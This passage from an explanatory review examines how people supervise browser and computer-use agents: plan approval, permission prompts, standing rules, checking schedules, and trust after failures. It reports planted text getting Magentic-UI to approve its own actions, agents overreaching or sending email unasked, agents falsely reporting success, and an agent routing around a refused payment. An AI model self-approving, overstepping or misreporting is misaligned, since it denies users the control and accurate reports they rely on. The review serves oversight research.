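| Approve risky actions | Before the payment | At the payment | At the payment |
| Approve a plan | Before the agent starts | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Approve a plan and risky actions | Before the agent starts and before the payment | At the payment | At the payment |

Approving every step gives Dana an earlier chance to catch the wrong day, but it doesn't help with the donation. The agent asks only about actions it takes, and it never clicks the donation box because the box is already ticked.

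The plan seems useless here because both problems arise after Dana approves it. The plan would help if the problem were in her request. If she had written "this weekend", the plan would show which day the agent had chosen, and she could correct it before the agent opened a page.

### Fewer bad actions, but no clear gain in stopping them

Chen and colleagues found that the strategy more reliably affected how often people faced a problematic action than how well they corrected one once it was visible. Problematic actions occurred less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to stop the remaining ones as much.

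Comparing how often people stop bad actions with and without a plan can understate how much planning helps their vigilance, because researchers can measure stopping only in runs where a bad action appears, and a plan changes which runs those are. Suppose 100 people supervise an agent without a plan and 100 with one. The agent can misunderstand the request, which people usually notice, or accept a hidden charge, which they usually miss. The plan prevents most of the misunderstandings but none of the hidden charges, so a larger share of the bad actions that remain are ones people usually miss.

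| | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstandings | 40, of which people stop 30 | 8, of which people stop 6 |
| Hidden charges | 40, of which people stop 10 | 40, of which people stop 10 |
| Share of bad actions stopped | 40 of 80 (50%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Runs in which a bad action goes through | 40 | 32 |

People in the two groups are equally good at spotting each kind of problem. The group with the plan stops a much smaller share of the bad actions that appear, because the plan has already removed the ones that are easy to spot, yet fewer of its members come to harm. Randomly assigning people to strategies doesn't solve this, because the plan changes the runs after the assignment. The fairest single measure is the share of all runs in which a bad action goes through, counting runs in which no bad action appeared.

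It is also unclear why planning reduced the number of bad actions. People may have corrected the plans, or the agent may have worked better because it had written instructions to follow. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a condition in which the agent writes a plan and follows it without human review. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from planning rather than human approval.

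No strategy was best on every questionnaire measure, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust. Such differences are hard to interpret unless researchers vary the stakes of a task separately from the kind of threat. If the high-stakes tasks contained planted instructions and the low-stakes tasks contained pre-ticked boxes, low trust on the high-stakes tasks could be a reaction to the stakes or to the planted instructions.

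Participants' comments suggested that intervening also depended on recognizing that a risky moment needed their judgment. Even if Dana is watching the screen and has a pause button, a button labeled "Continue" gives her little reason to pause the agent.

### How much does an approved plan settle?

Plans in Magentic-UI give little detail about how the agent will do a task. When Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks, the median plan had only two steps. The agent could take many actions within a step and change its approach without asking again, and its developers often saw it do more than the step described. For example, a person who approves the steps "find Saturday tickets" and "buy two" has approved the goal but very little of how the agent will reach it.

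The twelve people who ordered pizza and priced aquarium passes with Magentic-UI still liked the plans. Seven edited them in advance, usually to add a preference. Ten also tried to change the plan while the agent was working, but this didn't always succeed, and one complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Approving a plan therefore works best if the plan is easy to change later. However, three participants found it excessive to have to approve revisions they had asked for themselves.

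Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much help improves the agent's performance, using a language model to simulate the user. This simulated user gave feedback on the plan, answered when the agent asked for help, and supplied a final answer if the agent had none. They ran the test in spring 2025 on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing, reading files and writing code. The agent used GPT-4o throughout.

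| Who helped | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | n/a |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with notes on how to solve the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The best result was 84 correct answers instead of 49, but as many as 29 of the 35 extra correct answers might have come from the simulated user with notes. Its notes often contained the correct answer, and it gave the final answer itself on 18% of the questions, or about 29. The researchers tuned it not to reveal answers and report that it did so in only 6% of tasks, but that figure covers only the tasks in which the agent produced its own answer.

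With the stronger model, the agent asked for help on only about seven questions, so at least 13 of the 20 extra successes must have come from something else, such as feedback on the plan, answers the simulated user supplied, or luck. The published results don't separate these, so we can't tell from them how much approving a plan helps.

Mozannar and colleagues describe the simulations as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real people can step in whenever they like. But a simulated user also reads every plan and never gets bored, so real people could contribute more or less than the simulations suggest.

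Their security tests show that approvals protect users only if the agent can't approve its own actions. The researchers tried 24 hostile scenarios, including fake update pop-ups and planted instructions, and none succeeded against the default setup. The system asked before attempting risky actions, and it ran in an isolated environment without the user's passwords, so even an approved action couldn't have leaked much. The researchers were testing whether the prompts and barriers worked, not whether people would refuse risky actions. When they switched the protections off, planted text got the agent to log into its own control page and approve its own actions.

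### Every action, flagged actions or standing rules

The clearest evidence on how often to ask comes from a study of a simulated assistant, not a browser agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analyzed data from 113 US adults who worked outside the software industry. In August 2026, they supervised the assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and spending. The day's tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven were overreach, actions nobody had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

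One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a language model flagged. The third group set four standing rules before the day began. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, they each chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Every action | Flagged actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
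| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The first two columns come closest to a direct comparison of approving every action and approving only risky ones. When people saw every action, they blocked slightly more overreach, by less than half an action per person. Yan's comparisons with the third group have a margin of error of about twelve percentage points, so a six-point difference could easily be chance. Outcomes in the first two groups matched people's previously stated preferences about equally often, 75% and 74% of the time.

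This result partly supports both sides. Asking only about flagged actions removed eight prompts, which saved about 22 seconds and reduced protection little, if at all. But the extra prompts did not appear to make people careless, which is the usual objection to them, although eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The filter also performed unusually well, flagging all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones. Any overreach action it missed would have run without the user being asked.

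Some of the overreach was probably welcome. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would appreciate. They still approved 32% of the other overreaching actions. Nobody lost real money or privacy, so we can't tell how many of those approvals they would have regretted.

The third group, whose members wrote their own rules, blocked the least, even though writing rules seems to give people the most control. The main reason is that they mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who approved every action. Choosing "never" for private information would not have blocked any necessary action, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They didn't know what would come up that day, so keeping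 the decision open was reasonable at the time.

The comparison between 67% and 40% has the same selection problem as Chen and colleagues' stopping rates. People with rules saw only the actions their rules sent back to them, and those who had chosen "never" for a category had removed the actions they would have refused. We can check how much this could matter here, because we know the rules decided 46 overreach actions without asking. Even if people would have refused all 46, their approval rate would have been 133 out of 245, or 54%, still well above 40%.

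So selection alone doesn't explain the difference, but Yan's experiment can't show what does. Perhaps people relaxed because they believed their rules had dealt with the dangerous cases. Assignment to the groups also wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited some of the third group later, but the result was similar among the people recruited first. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling doesn't reliably indicate which design protects them.

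### How often to check a long task

An agent can also stop at intervals to let the person check its progress. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use three agents, including ChatGPT agent. When a result was wrong, participants tended to review the history from the beginning, find the error, correct it and redo the work from there. The researchers then built a model that places checks where they should minimize the total time this takes.

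A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 10 seconds each, and a person takes 20 seconds to do a check and always spots any error. If she finds one, the agent repeats everything since the last check and gets it right.

| When the person checks | Expected time if 1 step in 50 goes wrong | Expected time if 1 step in 500 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 906 s | 901 s |
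| After every 10 steps | 415 s | 366 s |
| Only at the end | 456 s | 337 s |

Checking every step takes roughly two to three times as long as the other options. With the weaker agent, occasional checks save time because they catch early errors before they spoil the whole run. With the stronger agent, errors are so rare that it is quicker to check only at the end. The right number of checks therefore falls as agents improve, and a checking schedule designed for a 2025 agent would probably interrupt people too often today.

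Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, both with the model's schedule of checks and with a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. This is good evidence for occasional checks over a single final check at the error rates in the experiment, but the study did not compare occasional checks with approving every step.

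The model is also based on time, which suits mistakes that people can undo, but redoing ten steps won't recover the money spent on a nonrefundable ticket. Dana therefore needs a check just before any payment, regardless of how long redoing the work would take.

### What people say they want

People seem to want some involvement but very little routine supervision. Of Zhou and colleagues' eight early participants, seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work. But six said they were unsure when to look if they could take over at any time, and one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

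Six of Magentic-UI's twelve users thought the agent didn't need permission to put an item in a cart. Two thought it asked for permission about as often as it should, and two would rather be asked too often than too rarely. Users who named actions that should require permission listed payments, emails and subscriptions. One said that watching the agent continuously "defeats the whole purpose".

Five of the twelve participants wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague, such as what their budget was or whether they were vegan before it recommended a restaurant. An agent that asks only about risky actions wouldn't ask these questions, because adding a restaurant to a shortlist is harmless and easy to reverse, but it may choose badly without knowing what the person likes. Four participants also wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action, which would help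 someone who wants to buy the tickets without the donation.

The twelve participants rated the system fairly well, giving it 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. This could be because of the prompts, the agent's slowness, or a lack of errands to give it.

The study in which a researcher posed as an agent for 20 users offers a broader list of needs (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*). After eight practitioners commented on a first draft, the list covered how people phrase requests, what the agent explains, which controls people have, and what they believe the agent can do. The controls included granting permission for high-impact actions and taking part when the agent changes its plan. Cheng and colleagues report that people's needs differed and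 depended on the situation, so one fixed level of supervision probably won't suit everyone.

Liang and colleagues report that 612 quotes from these 20 people revealed no need missing from the list. This is mildly reassuring about the list's coverage, but researchers who start with a list of categories may be inclined to fit new comments into it. Designers also can't use this result to decide how many prompts to show.

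heise online's *Apple Study* summarizes the same research as showing that people prefer a transparent agent to a more powerful one whose workings they can't see. This is a stronger claim than the design can support. Participants used one pretend agent and talked about it, and did not choose between a transparent agent and a more capable opaque one. People may well say they value transparency and then pick whichever agent gets the tickets.

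Software practitioners have more practice with permission requests, but they don't apply one standard either. In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they examined requests more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. Several skipped the agent's reasoning because it was too long. Time pressure is a concern because a person in a hurry may have just as much to lose.

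### Do frequent prompts protect people or wear them out?

The best argument for asking about every step is that it doesn't rely on software to recognize danger. Yan separately tested a language model that sorts tools into categories so that a person's rules can apply to them. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Even when the system referred uncertain cases to the person, 11% got through, because the model often chose the wrong category with high confidence.

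The argument against approving every step is that people stop reading what they approve. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, 65% of the reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably became more likely to approve. They also put less effort into comments, which the paper interprets as a sign of habituation. That is plausible, but better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments.

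*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many requests can make a system less safe, partly because an attacker could flood a tired reviewer with them. This conclusion comes from a model, not from measurements of people, but it identifies a tradeoff between showing a reviewer more dangerous actions and making her less likely to refuse them. The share of dangerous actions she stops is the share she sees multiplied by the share of those she refuses. If a filter shows her 86% of them, asking about everything is safer unless the extra requests cut her refusal rate by more than 14%, for example from 50% to below 43%.

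In Yan's short session, the extra prompts didn't reduce refusals at all. In Anthropic's longer test with paid developers, the refusal rate for a dangerous command was roughly 70% lower after more than 50 prompts than early in a session. A filter like Yan's would reduce refusals far less. The filter is therefore probably safer than constant approval for an agent that takes hundreds of actions. For a ticket purchase with a dozen clicks, the two are probably about equally safe, and constant approval mostly wastes time.

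People can also escape constant prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval. These reports can't show how common this is, since people rarely report uses where nothing went wrong. But they suggest that if an agent asks for approval at every step, some users may turn approval off altogether.

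*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) described screening by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both strong security and few interruptions, and found no product using it. Some of the consumer agents described earlier now have modes that come close to it. Fixed rules are still useful, because a hostile page may mislead the model that judges the risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit form of oversight to each type of serious action, such as transferring money, deleting files or messaging other people.

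For web errands, the evidence therefore best supports a short plan when the request is ambiguous, followed by fixed prompts before actions the person can't undo. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a brief countdown that lets the person cancel, similar to CowPilot's five-second delay. No study has yet compared this combination with approving every step over weeks of real errands, and the evidence for each part comes from a different kind of agent.

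Fewer prompts will help only if people can understand them. In 31 of the 290 reports about file agents, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Approving steps one at a time can also hide their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem with an approval screen that groups the evidence by combined consequences. For Dana, a useful payment prompt would show Sunday's date and the $10 donation beside the total, instead of asking whether the agent may click "Pay".

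## What happens to trust and vigilance after the agent makes a mistake?

No study seems to have measured people's trust in a browser agent before and after it made a mistake. The closest evidence comes from studies of coding agents, a simulated assistant, a chat-based agent and AI answers about videos. It suggests that people often trust flawed work because it looks orderly, that a visible failure makes them more careful for a short time at most, and that how much they say they trust an AI is a poor guide to how closely they will check its work.

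### What a before-and-after study would look like

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) links agents' failures to a loss of trust. To measure how much trust people lose and for how long, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly how much they trust the agent, as *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) did with a robot in two construction tasks.

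| When people rated their trust | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot started | 65.3 | n/a |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After an apology and a sad face | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Each failure lowered trust by about 20 points, and trust regained 44% and 38% of the loss after the apologies. It was almost back to its earlier peak after the next success. These averages don't show how far trust would have recovered without an apology.

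Browser agents may not produce the same curve. The robot's failures were obvious, but Dana might not learn that her museum tickets are for Sunday until she arrives on Saturday.

### Losing trust is different from watching more closely

Suppose an agent has bought tickets for Dana correctly 19 times, then picks the wrong day on the twentieth errand. She might lose trust in it and buy her own tickets from then on, which leaves her with nothing to supervise. Or she might still think the agent is good at errands but check the date on every order. She has then become more vigilant, though her trust has hardly changed. She could also tell a researcher that she trusts the agent less, then approve the next order without reading it.

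Checking the date is probably the most sensible response. One failure in 20 lowers the agent's record only from 100% to 95%, so it is weak evidence about general reliability. It is stronger evidence of a particular weakness, because an agent that misread one calendar may well misread another. Asking her how much she trusts the agent would measure the small drop in trust but not the more useful change, which is that she now checks the date.

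*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) measured trust and delegation separately. Fifty-six students in Milan each answered seven questions about videos of everyday tasks (for example, what happened after a person held a blanket). They then saw an answer labeled as the AI's, rated their trust from 0 to 4, and said how they would handle a similar task in future.

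The students saw answers prepared in advance and did not work with an agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had generated the answers, except for 27 of the 56 students, who saw correct answers from the dataset, which the researchers presented as the AI's. The study is therefore evidence only about the general link between trusting a system and being willing to hand over control.

| Choice for a similar future task | Trust of 0 to 2 | Trust of 3 or 4 |
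|---|---|---|
| Reject the AI's help | 88 | 26 |
| Use it and verify the answer | 84 | 146 |
| Delegate fully | 3 | 45 |

Across the 392 trials, trust and delegation were moderately correlated (0.52). Students delegated fully in 21% of the high-trust trials, compared with 2% of the lower-trust trials. They kept control in the other 172 high-trust trials (79%), including 26 in which they refused to use the AI at all.

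The 79% probably overstates how often trusting users check. The students were choosing a policy for an imaginary task, so they could promise to verify without doing the work, whereas Dana would have to open the order and read it.

Two of the study's exploratory results suggest that delegation can change when trust doesn't. The thirteen students who saw a set of answers with deliberate errors chose more cautious policies than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for trust. Students also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, while their trust showed no such trend. The error group was small and not randomly assigned, and the trend in delegation could reflect fatigue or familiarity. But if the same happened with an agent, a company that tracked only trust ratings would miss both changes.

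### Why people trusted plans that could not work

An error can't make people more careful if they mistake it for good work. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an assistant running on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. The assistant worked in a simulation rather than a browser, but its six tasks were like those people might give a web agent. It first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into an action.

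The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60 to 64. About half the participants could edit the assistant's plan, and the rest had to accept it. In each half, some could approve or correct each action as the assistant worked, while for the others it ran automatically. At both the planning and execution stages, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the assistant to produce a correct outcome. They also filled in a general trust questionnaire at the end.

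Three of the original plans were flawed. The table shows how often the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted them, and how often the errand succeeded when everything was automatic. The trust figures were calculated from the published group averages.

| Errand | Original plan | People who trusted the plan | Automatic runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
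| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 96% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 85% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their answers did not help identify which plans had flaws.

In the currency errand, the user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. A user who compared the plan with the request would have found everything there in a sensible order, but to spot the problem, they had to remember that rule from the tutorial. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

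He and colleagues write in their abstract that users "can easily mistrust" agents with plausible plans, meaning that people trust them when they shouldn't. That is fair for the currency errand, but their measure exaggerates the problem elsewhere. They asked people about the outcome, then scored the answers by the quality of the plan. People who trusted the credit card plan were therefore marked wrong, although the automatic assistant usually paid the bill, and they got credit for trusting the trip plan even when the assistant chose an unsuitable itinerary, as it nearly always did.

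The currency errand also comes close to a before-and-after measurement of trust, though the researchers don't present it as one. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, about 84% trusted it, and 54% trusted the execution even though it left out an exchange and the result was wrong every time. Some people apparently noticed the error, but the two questions were about different stages, so the drop can't be attributed to the error alone. Because the researchers gave the general questionnaire only at the end, we can't tell whether the failure affected anyone's trust on the next errand.

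People who could edit the plans were no better at telling good plans from bad, and they answered the general trust questionnaire in about the same way. They did become less confident in the plans, but that didn't mean they supervised better. Their edits fixed roughly one in ten currency errands, but they also broke some correct alarm plans, and the success rate on the alarm errand fell from about 92% to 78%. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People might have read more carefully if the assistant had been exchanging their own money.

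### Does a visible failure keep people alert?

Many people say that they pay closer attention after an obvious mistake. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one person said that an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent, to test how long this effect lasts.

Each person did three tasks, saw the results, and did three more. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent flaw, and one that visibly failed the automatic tests and had a comment explaining the problem. The silently flawed program passed the tests, which participants knew covered only basic functions. In one task, for example, the program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. A person could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

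| Position of the silent flaw within a round | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| Before the visible failure | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Immediately after it | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it and one correct program | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The researchers see preliminary evidence that a visible failure renews attention and that the effect fades after a single success. But the share of flaws people fixed fell from 50% to 9%, and a return to their usual level of care would explain a drop only to about 39%. Perhaps the correct program made them unusually complacent, but it is at least as likely that the 9% is partly due to chance, since it comes from only six people.

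The comparison has other weaknesses. Some flaws were much harder than others, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round, so "before" in the second round means only before that round's failure. The published rows also add up to 27 fixes, but the reported total is 28. The missing fix probably belongs in the middle row, where it would change little.

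Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent flaws before and after a visible failure. Any immediate benefit is uncertain, because 50% isn't much higher than 39%, and the study gives no good reason to expect renewed attention to last.

Seeing their results between the rounds may have helped people more. They fixed 28% of the silent flaws in the first round and 51% in the second. About nine in ten did extra checks in both rounds, but in the second round more of the checks tested something the task required, and people more often understood what the results meant. Their average confidence that the finished program was right barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

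This looks like better checking without a loss of trust, although confidence in a finished program isn't the same as trust in the agent that wrote it. Seeing their results could have helped participants by revealing errors that the tests had missed. A failed test doesn't reveal such errors, and might even reassure people that the tests catch mistakes. But everyone saw their results, so practice could explain the improvement just as well. Participants may also have become suspicious of the study itself. One said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions," which Dana has no reason to suspect when she buys museum tickets.

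Throughout, people's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a flaw. When they missed a silent flaw, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the flaw and 3.49 when they didn't.

The researchers also looked for signs of attention in eye movements and in heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch, but none reliably distinguished tasks where people fixed a flaw from tasks where they missed it. Overall, participants' eyes stopped on fewer points per minute when they fixed a flaw, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who had fixed one flaw and missed another. Time distinguished the two outcomes better. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, and they spent a larger share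 of the time not typing when they fixed it. Part of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so the difference doesn't measure attention alone.

If browsing works in a similar way, the errors Dana notices may not help her find the ones that matter. A declined card is easier to notice than a ticket for the wrong day. Designers can make some failures easier to see. Chang and colleagues used a colored status window that turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, and their system paused the agent after more than eight. The window wouldn't have changed color after one wrong click on a calendar followed by a smooth checkout.

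### When the agent succeeds but oversteps

People can also object to an agent whose output has no mistakes. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call it delegation regret when users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent took an action they wouldn't have authorized. They observed 20 computer science students using OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, for five tasks on a test computer. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

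| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email task stands out because all 20 students commented that the agent had sent the message without checking with them. Pochampally and colleagues think they did so because the email was both irreversible and visible to another person. The file task had higher stakes, but the agent only gave advice, which the student could check before submitting anything.

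It's less clear that the agent exceeded its authority, because the task was to draft the email and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The agent had violated an expectation the students hadn't stated. The schedule task is a better example of overstepping, because the agent saved a file nobody had requested, which surprised eight students.

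The evidence for regret is also weaker than the ratings. The researchers identified regret from students' comments on the most confusing or risky part of each task, a prompt that invites complaints. The email task had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may be due to a worse email.

Still, the ratings illustrate the difference between losing trust and wanting to watch. Students strongly wanted the agent to ask before it sent an email, but they didn't report needing to supervise that task significantly more than the others. A single prompt before the email was sent might have satisfied them.

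The students' drop in trust on the email task doesn't seem to have carried over to the next one. If they did the tasks in the order listed, as the description suggests, their trust fell from 3.90 to 3.10 with the email, then rose to 3.95 when the agent compared internship offers. Perhaps they forgave the agent, or perhaps they distrusted it only with email. The researchers would have needed a second email task to tell which.

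*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a design that more cleanly separates the effect of overstepping on trust from that of poor work. Participants read simulated week-long logs and rate their trust at days 2, 4 and 7. In some logs the assistant respects the user's wishes, and in others it keeps acting without the approval the user wanted or keeps making suggestions after the user has delegated the job. Every task ends correctly, so a decline in trust can't be due to wrong results. However, participants are only reading about someone else's assistant, and may be more forgiving than they would be if it had written to their own professor.

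### When the agent reports a success that did not happen

A false report of success is particularly harmful to vigilance because it removes the user's reason to check. Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ReUseIt* that "user trust can collapse" when an agent misreports its own behavior. They worked with web agents built on Magentic-UI and GPT-4o, so the setting is close to ordinary browsing. But the conclusion rests on remarks by two of nine participants, who were watching recordings, and the study had no trust scale. One said that the agent often reported success when it hadn't really succeeded, and expected its messages to be of little help in such cases. These remarks are good evidence that false reports frustrate people, but they don't show how much trust people lose or whether they check more afterwards.

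Liu and colleagues tried to make the reports more accurate. Their system runs a task many times, collects the agent's typical failures, and turns them into checks. For example, before the agent presses the search button on a flight site, it might have to confirm that the form shows the right number of passengers. A model compares each check with a screenshot. If a check fails, the agent tries again up to three times, then reports to the user where it got stuck and why. On 15 kinds of web task, the system raised the agent's success rate from 24% to 70%.

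One participant liked the checks because "you don't have to watch the agent very carefully". Watching less would be sensible if the checks caught nearly everything, but a check that wrongly passes reassures the user at the point where the agent usually fails. The study doesn't report how often this happened. GPT-4o made similar mistakes when the researchers used it to judge whether whole runs had succeeded. They compared 45 of its verdicts with a person's, and the published rates imply that four of the 27 runs it passed had failed. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a user who has stopped watching would be less likely to notice those that remain.

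### What people want the agent to do about the damage

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people prefer an agent to repair harm it has caused. They had a language model write scenarios in which an agent had done damage, along with plans for recovery. Twenty people with programming skills explained what they liked and disliked about such plans, and the researchers turned their answers into eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, communication and respect for the user's choices. Then 230 people compared 1,130 pairs of plans, rating each plan on the eight qualities and choosing the better one in each pair.

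People tended to choose plans that were fast and tightly focused on the problem, even when those plans were less thorough or did less to prevent a repeat. If Dana shared this preference, she would want the agent to exchange her Sunday tickets for Saturday ones, and wouldn't much care whether it also checked its past orders for similar mistakes. The preference depended on the situation, and in mental health support scenarios, for instance, communication and the user's autonomy mattered more.

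These averages don't show how often people disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people judged, Cohen's kappa was 0.15. If people picked each of the two plans about equally often, they agreed on roughly 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, but some of the plans may also have been equally good, and some annotators may have been careless. The same people rated the plans' qualities and chose between the plans, so they may have given high marks for speed to a plan they already preferred for another reason.

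The researchers trained a small model on these judgments to choose among ten recovery plans for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who compared complete recoveries on a simulated desktop preferred this agent's work to that of Sonnet 4.5 without the small model's help an estimated 67% of the time.

None of this measures trust, and the annotators were reading about harm to someone else. People may want a quick repair and still be wary after it. Research on other systems suggests that explaining the error helps. According to the review in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), people's trust in robots recovers more after a specific explanation than after a generic acknowledgement, and people trust a robot that attempts a repair more than one that does nothing. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users also broadly prefer apologies that explain what went wrong, though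 they disagreed about what a chatbot should say after making something up.

However, restoring trust is a doubtful goal if the agent hasn't improved. If the agent still misreads calendars, an apology that persuades Dana to stop checking dates would make her worse off. An explanation that the agent clicked the wrong column would be more useful, because she would know what to check next time, whether or not she felt better about it.

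Dana also needs to know what the agent can't repair. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a prototype that sorts actions by whether the agent can reverse them, offset them or do neither. The agent can untick a box or send a cancellation after a mistaken message, but it can't take back a completed payment. Before the user undoes anything, the prototype shows which steps it can restore and marks those it can't. In a small automated test, it restored the earlier state in four of six attempts, while two ordinary agents without an undo function failed in all eight of theirs. If Dana saw the payment marked, she would know to contact the museum herself while it could still exchange the tickets.

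## Do watching and intervening follow how often the agent actually fails?

No one knows whether people watch browser agents more closely, or intervene more, when the agents fail more often. Studies of how people react to a single mistake don't answer this, because someone may check more carefully after one error and still supervise a good agent and a bad one in much the same way. The available evidence comes from a survey of experienced users, tests of the agents themselves, and studies that each used a single error rate.

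### A test of calibration

To judge whether someone's supervision is calibrated, a researcher needs to know what share of the agent's wrong actions the person stops, what share of its right actions they stop, and whether either share changes when the agent becomes more or less reliable. The first share isn't enough, since a person who refuses everything will stop every wrong action.

An action should count as stopped only if its effect never happens. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* pointed out that an agent may look for another way to do something after a person refuses permission. If Dana refuses to let the agent pay for Sunday tickets and it then buys them from a reseller, she has not stopped the mistake.

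Suppose a reviewer checks 400 of an agent's results. She rejects half of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones, however reliable the agent is.

| | Agent wrong 30% of the time | Agent wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results she rejects | 60 of 120 | 10 of 20 |
| Right results she rejects | 42 of 280 | 57 of 380 |
| Accepted results that are wrong | 60 of 298 (20%) | 10 of 333 (3%) |
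| Rejections that are mistaken | 42 of 102 (41%) | 57 of 67 (85%) |

Her rejections fall from 102 to 67 although she judges each result exactly as before, so the drop in the total doesn't show that she has learned to trust the better agent. The same problem affects Anthropic's figures for its own staff, who intervened less per session as Claude Code became more successful. They may have adjusted to a better tool, or they may have reacted to errors as they always had and met fewer of them.

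### Why each alarm means less when the agent improves

With the weaker agent, 59% of the reviewer's rejections are correct, compared with only 15% with the better agent. She is just as good at spotting errors, but the better agent produces far more correct results that she might wrongly reject and far fewer errors for her to catch.

Whether she should still act on her doubts depends on what an error costs. If every rejection costs her $2 worth of time, she spends $204 to catch 60 errors with the weaker agent, or $3.40 each, and $134 to catch ten with the better agent, or $13.40 each. Acting on a doubt would still make sense for $50 nonrefundable museum tickets, but probably not for a shopping list.

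As the agent improves, a sensible person may stop a smaller share of its wrong actions because she needs a stronger reason to object. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean she is being careless, but it is worrying if the rate falls just as much for errors that are hard or impossible to undo.

People seem to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this in people labeling data rather than supervising agents, and found that they also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rarer. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but it didn't help in that case because most people made the same mistake.

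Even so, the better agent would probably leave the user better off. If the reviewer in the example relaxed so much that she caught only six of its 20 errors, she would miss most of them, but only 14 would get through, compared with 60 from the weaker agent.

### How often do web agents fail now?

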